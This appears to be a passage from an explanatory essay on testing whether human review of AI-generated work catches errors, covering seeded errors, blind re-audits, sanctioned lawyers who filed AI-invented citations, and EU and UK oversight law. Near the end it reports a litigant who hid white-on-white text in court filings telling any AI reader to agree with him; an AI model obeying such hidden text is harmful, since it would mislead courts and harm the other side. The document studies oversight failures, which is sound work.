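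The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on tax and the other on quantities, they will find few of the same errors however thorough they are. If both review in the same way, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. If they have found 32 errors and the estimated total is 40, the work needs another review. An estimate that no errors remain is much weaker evidence, because two people who miss the same kinds of error can easily produce it.

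### Rechecking approved work blind

In a blind re-audit, a second person checks a random sample of approved work without seeing the first reviewer's decision or notes. The Houston laboratory does this with some firearms cases. In these blind verifications, it hides the first examiner's conclusions, which the second examiner can normally read, and a manager compares the two results afterwards.

Suppose a bookkeeper reviews 1,000 invoices, correctly rejects 30 and approves the other 970. A colleague rechecks 194 of the approved ones, or one in five, and finds four errors. That suggests about 20 errors among all 970, so the bookkeeper caught 30 of about 50, or 60%. With only four errors in the sample, the true catch rate could be from under 40% to about 85%. The colleague will miss some errors too, which makes the bookkeeper look better than they are.

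Mixing in some rejected invoices helps keep the colleague from assuming that everything in the pile has passed. A re-audit takes longer than seeding errors, but it uses real ones. A company could seed errors every week and run a re-audit every few months to see whether the two methods produce similar results.

### Comparing work with and without review

The most direct way to test whether review changes anything is to compare reviewed work with unreviewed work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found later. These records could cover random samples of the work.

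But such records can mislead if the company chose what to review. In the week described earlier, 24 of the 160 invoices with warning signs were wrong, compared with one in a sample of 150 without them. If the bookkeeper reviews only the 160 and catches 60% of their errors, about 6% of the reviewed invoices are still wrong. That is nine times the 0.7% rate among the others, so review would seem to make errors more common.

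Random assignment avoids this. The company could take 1,200 ordinary invoices, have a randomly chosen half skip review, and then audit them all thoroughly before paying. If 30 of the 600 unreviewed invoices and 12 of the 600 reviewed ones are wrong, review lowered the error rate by three percentage points, with a 95% interval of about one to five. The comparison also counts errors that reviewers introduce by changing correct entries, which a test with seeded errors could miss.

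At four minutes per invoice, the audit would take 80 hours, and it would need to be much larger if the agent made few errors. The company shouldn't try it on the €40,000 invoices. Keeping the agent's original version of each output and counting how many of the reviewers' changes corrected an error would take less work.

### Approval rates, seconds and comments

Most companies already log how reviewers behave, but those figures are a poor substitute for a test. A careful reviewer and one who checks nothing can have the same approval rate. Reviewers can also manipulate the rate easily. If a manager expects them to reject 5% of invoices, they can meet the target by rejecting invoices for trivial formatting faults.

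The time spent on each item is more informative when it is very short, because nobody can open a delivery note and compare it with a ledger entry in one second. A long time is weak evidence of a careful check, since the reviewer may have left the invoice open during lunch. If the company requires two minutes per invoice, some reviewers will just wait out the time before clicking.

The number of comments falls when the agent improves, even if reviewers are as careful as before. It rises when reviewers comment on trivial matters or have an AI tool draft their comments, as one engineer at Manji's company does. Counting only the comments that led to a corrected error would be better, though someone would still have to judge which ones did.

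American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports advice from Leigh Coney, a consultant, to ask reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an output. Reviewers who are confident but often wrong may be complacent. The company can make this comparison only if it knows how accurate the reviewers are, so it makes sense to ask about seeded outputs.

These figures are still useful for deciding where to test. If the typical review time drops from 90 seconds to 20 and nobody has changed the screen or the invoices, the company should plant some errors there.

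### Objections to testing people

Reviewers may feel that seeded errors are a trap. They would have reason to resent them if a manager disciplined someone for missing eight of 20, since that result is so imprecise. Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. The company can also tell reviewers that it plants errors, without saying when, and use the misses to improve the process. If most reviewers miss the same wrong tax rate, they may have no easy way to look up the right one. Some reviewers may even welcome the feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that regular feedback could motivate screeners, who otherwise rarely learn how well they are doing.

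Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, with 83 screeners and 600 images from an airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because the bomb lay at a different angle from everything around it. Screeners found these more easily, but the overall effect was small. They missed 11.7% of the threats, and would have missed 12.8% without the artificial look. Leaving out the images of bags with little in them had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about ten percentage points. A company should therefore plant errors in long, messy invoices as well as in simple ones. It should also let reviewers report suspected seeds, so that it can count those separately.

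People may also be more careful when they know someone is testing them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms* likewise warns that declared tests may inflate accuracy. This is a serious problem for an annual test that everyone knows about. It matters less if planted errors arrive all year, because any extra care then applies to the real work too. But the catch rate is measured while reviewers expect planted errors, and it may fall if the company stops planting them.

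Feedback can also create a false sense of safety. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system added nothing to it. A reviewer who reports an error and learns that it wasn't planted should investigate, since the error may be real.

### Signs that a review step has become nominal

A review step is nominal if it is formally in place but changes almost nothing. Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, so the company should run the test before concluding that a step is nominal.

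| Sign | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reject far fewer outputs than the agent is known to get wrong | Blind re-audit of approved outputs |
| Approvals come faster than anyone could open the source | Seeded errors that only the source document reveals |
| Reviewers comment often, but mostly on style | Count of errors corrected between the agent's version and the final one |
| A second reviewer almost never disagrees with the first | Second review with the first decision hidden |
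| Reviewers keep catching the same kind of error | Seeded errors of kinds not used before |
| Rejected work sometimes goes out anyway | Rejection of a seeded output, followed through to the last step |
| Nobody can name an error that review has stopped | Random comparison of low-risk work with and without review |

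## Who answers for an approved error

In most organisations, the person who signs off on a piece of work answers for it, whether or not they examined it. If a company pays a supplier twice, the bookkeeper who approved the second invoice answers for the mistake, even if they never opened the invoice. That seems fair if the bookkeeper could have checked it, but much less fair if the company allowed two minutes per invoice and kept the delivery notes in a system the bookkeeper couldn't open.

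### Lawyers who signed without checking

Courts provide the best-documented cases, because a lawyer's signature has a defined meaning. In Florida, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have read it and that, to their knowledge, it has good grounds. Since June 2026, the signer also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited."

*Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association* (Rothstein-Youakim, 2026), a Florida appeals court opinion, lists 46 AI errors in two briefs by one lawyer. At least 31 involved real cases that didn't support what the lawyer cited them for. Checking that each case existed would have missed those errors, so the lawyer needed to read the cases. The other side pointed out two bad citations, and the lawyer's reply then added 15 more errors. The court fined him $1,500, ordered him to pay the other side's fees for answering the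 brief, and referred him to the state bar, which handles discipline.

Signing a colleague's work carries a risk too. In a Wyoming case cited by Rothstein-Youakim, the court imposed a $3,000 fine on the lawyer who drafted a brief with fake cases and $1,000 fines on each of the lawyers who signed it. In a Delaware case, however, three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

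The most serious recent sanction came on 24 November 2026, when the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had cited four cases that don't exist. When a federal court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them. She had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so the penalty was only partly for AI errors.

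### The corrected draft that stayed on the computer

*JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a decision by another Florida appeal court, concerns a lawyer who normally let AI software research and draft a document, then verified every citation himself. He told the court that he had removed the fake citations from this petition, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft.

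The court referred him to the bar anyway. If his account is true, the review failed at its last step, approving the exact version that will be used. But the court also read the draft he said he had meant to file and found a serious omission. The draft didn't mention that the court had no power to hear this kind of petition, which had been settled law since at least 1979. A lawyer can verify every citation in a draft and still miss a case it should have cited.

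Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, uses the case in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* to argue that "human review" can refer to three different controls. Reviewers have to see everything that matters, they need a way to verify it, and their approval has to stay attached to the version that goes out. Hopkins also describes AI-generated court transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Nobody could have found the problem by rereading the forgeries. The opposing lawyers ordered an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had never certified the documents.

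### Consulting reports with invented sources

Deloitte reportedly made the same kind of mistake in work for two governments. *As Companies Embrace Agentic AI, a New Kind of ‘Slop’ Is Emerging* (Urwin, 2025) describes a report for Australia's employment department that contained fake citations and other AI errors. Deloitte refunded part of its fee. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report for a Canadian* (Paoli, 2025), the firm's healthcare report for a Canadian province attributed several nonexistent studies to real researchers.

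KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after several organisations objected that its claims about how they used AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). A month later, PwC was found to have published Middle East reports that contained made-up sources and a footnote with a web address ending in "chatgpt.com" (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*).

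The reviewers seem to have failed to open the sources. Whoever approved KPMG's report could have asked the organisations it described whether the claims were true. The accounts don't establish who approved the reports or what the reviewers checked, so some may have checked other parts carefully.

### What the case counts can tell us

The best-known list of such court cases is the database that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has kept since 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In the UK, a barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

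Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, whether or not a lawyer was punished. Many of those people had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction.

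The number of cases seems to be falling. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. But the latest figures may rise, because the database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of those must have come from earlier quarters. Courts also take months to rule, so a fall in decisions reflects filings made months earlier. And lawyers may now be citing real cases that don't support their argument instead of invented ones, which judges and opponents are less likely to notice.

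Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors passed unnoticed. Court filings are also public, and an opponent is paid to find fault with them, while an internal sales forecast has neither safeguard. The cases show that people sign work they haven't checked, but not how often.

### What the law counts as human review

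A law can require only that a person be present, or it can require that the person's review be effective. European rules fall somewhere between the two. They cover systems and decisions that can seriously affect people, such as those in hiring or lending, so they don't cover supplier invoices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as hiring and credit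 scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The word "effectively" suggests a review that works, but the detailed requirements cover what overseers can do, and neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A hiring manager could understand the tool, know about automation bias, have an override button, and still accept half of the tool's wrong recommendations. Awareness is a particularly weak requirement, since general warnings about AI's mistakes have had little effect in experiments.

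Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception applies, people can usually still demand that a person intervene. A company can avoid the article altogether by involving a person in the decision, which gives it a reason to appoint a reviewer who does very little.

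European regulators anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require oversight to be meaningful rather than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. So a bank employee who nearly always follows the score doesn't make the decision a human one.

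The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Companies may make most such decisions if they tell people, let them object, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the ICO's recruitment guidance, described earlier, a manager who only glances at red-rated applications isn't meaningfully involved.

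The UK change gives companies less reason to hire a nominal reviewer, because they can admit that the decision is automatic. But if a person looks at a decision only when someone complains, errors that nobody notices will stand, and a rejected applicant rarely knows that the tool misread their CV.

The table compares these rules with Florida's rule for lawyers.

| Rule | What it requires | Does the review have to work? |
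|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | Partly: oversight must be effective, but nobody has to measure the catch rate |
| GDPR, Article 22, and the regulators' guidelines | A reviewer with real influence on the decision | Partly: the reviewer must be able to change the result, but may still miss errors |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards if there is none | Partly, for the same reason |
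| Florida's rule on signatures | Citations that exist and are accurate | Yes: the signer answers for the result |

Florida can demand a correct result because anyone can look up a citation. A hiring decision has no correct answer to look up, so a law about hiring has to rely more on how the reviewer reached the decision.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks many of these rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also argued that because the policies assume people can, a government may adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official is also the easiest person to blame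 when something goes wrong.

The experiments on catch rates support the first objection. If people accept about half of an AI system's wrong answers, adding a person doesn't make an unreliable system safe. The second objection is harder to prove, because it depends on what a government would have done without the rule. It might have dropped the algorithm or used it with no human review.

One reply is that a rule can require proof that the review works, such as results from a test with deliberately planted errors. Hopkins wants organisations to show that their reviewers can catch realistic failures under normal working conditions. Green's own proposal is similar but more demanding. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. It would also have to let the public review and approve both before going ahead.

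Testing would answer much of the first objection, though somebody would still have to decide what catch rate is good enough. It wouldn't answer the second. Suppose a benefits agency uses an algorithm to flag possible fraud, and reviewers catch 90% of the cases in which it misapplies the agency's criteria. If the criteria themselves are unfair, for example because they count frequent changes of address as suspicious, the high catch rate only makes the system look better than it is. Green therefore wants the agency to justify the algorithm itself before anyone discusses who will check it.

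### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she points out that this reverses the car's design, because the human takes the damage and protects the technology's reputation.

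One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the confused crew put the plane into a stall. Much of the public discussion concentrated on the pilots' fatal mistakes, even though they had suddenly had to take over from automation that had done most of the flying.

Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could end up in this position. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT, it told users "you're always in control" because they could approve important actions or interrupt at any time. But a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, being able to control it, and intervening in time.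 A company that provides only the last of these can still blame the user for the agent's errors.

Most of the sanctioned lawyers don't fit Elish's description. They chose to use AI, could open every case they cited, and could have declined to file. The Delaware lawyer who got the brief at the last minute comes closer, which may be why the judge spared him. It is reasonable to hold a reviewer responsible for an error that got through if they could have found it with the time and documents available, and could have stopped it. Otherwise, responsibility belongs with whoever designed the review.

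The AI's developer may share responsibility for an approved error. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai discusses recent cases from China, Germany and the US and concludes that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing the risk of invented output. But a company can't count on recovering its losses from the provider, and an employee who approved the output can still lose their job before the dispute is resolved.

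### What a reviewer needs

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for escaped errors only if the company provides five things:

- **Time.** The company should know how long a proper check takes and include it in the plan.
- **Competence.** The reviewer has to know the job well enough to recognise a wrong entry. If only two people in the office can do that, the safeguard weakens when one of them leaves, even though the written procedure stays the same.
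- **Access to sources.** The bookkeeper needs the delivery notes and the ordering system as well as the agent's summary. Reviewers may also need to see what the software reads. Hopkins describes a litigant in Connecticut who hid white text on a white background in court filings, telling any AI system that read them to agree with him.
- **Power to refuse.** A rejection has to stop the payment, and the reviewer shouldn't suffer for the delay. Someone who can only add a comment is advising the person who decides, so that person should sign.
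- **A workload limit.** There should be a number of items per day above which the rest wait, or go out marked as unchecked under the name of the manager who released them.

Without a limit, a quota decides how much time each item gets. Suppose the bookkeeper has seven hours a day for reviewing, which is 420 minutes, and a quota of 210 invoices. The time for each is

$$\frac{420 \text{ minutes}}{210 \text{ invoices}} = 2 \text{ minutes}.$$

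If a careful check takes four minutes, the bookkeeper can do at most 105 a day, so even a well-trained and willing bookkeeper can't do 210.

The earlier example assumed that a quick two-minute check catches 20% of errors and a careful four-minute check catches 90%. If 5% of the 210 invoices are wrong, there are about ten errors. A bookkeeper who meets the quota by checking every invoice quickly catches about two of them. One who checks half the invoices carefully and leaves the rest unread catches nearly five, but looks less productive in the manager's report. The manager who set the quota should answer for the eight or so errors that the quick checks miss.

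### After the error comes out

How people respond to an error affects the penalty they face. In a 2026 case that Vaquill describes, a US appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had taken responsibility and been more forthcoming. Another court told lawyers to alert the court and their opponents immediately and to disclose where the error came from.

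Correcting a mistake includes correcting whatever depends on it. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake citations but left in the legal claims the citations were supposed to support, and the court called it a cover-up. A consultant who removes an invented study from a report likewise has to reconsider every recommendation that relied on it.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents set clear procedures for reporting failures, arrange independent reviews, and make sure they can get the relevant records. The records should include the conditions the reviewer worked under: how many items they had that day, which documents they could open, and whether anyone had overruled an earlier rejection. A bookkeeper who discovers on Monday that the payments they approved on Friday used the old tax rate has a good reason to keep quiet if the company looks only for the name on the approval.
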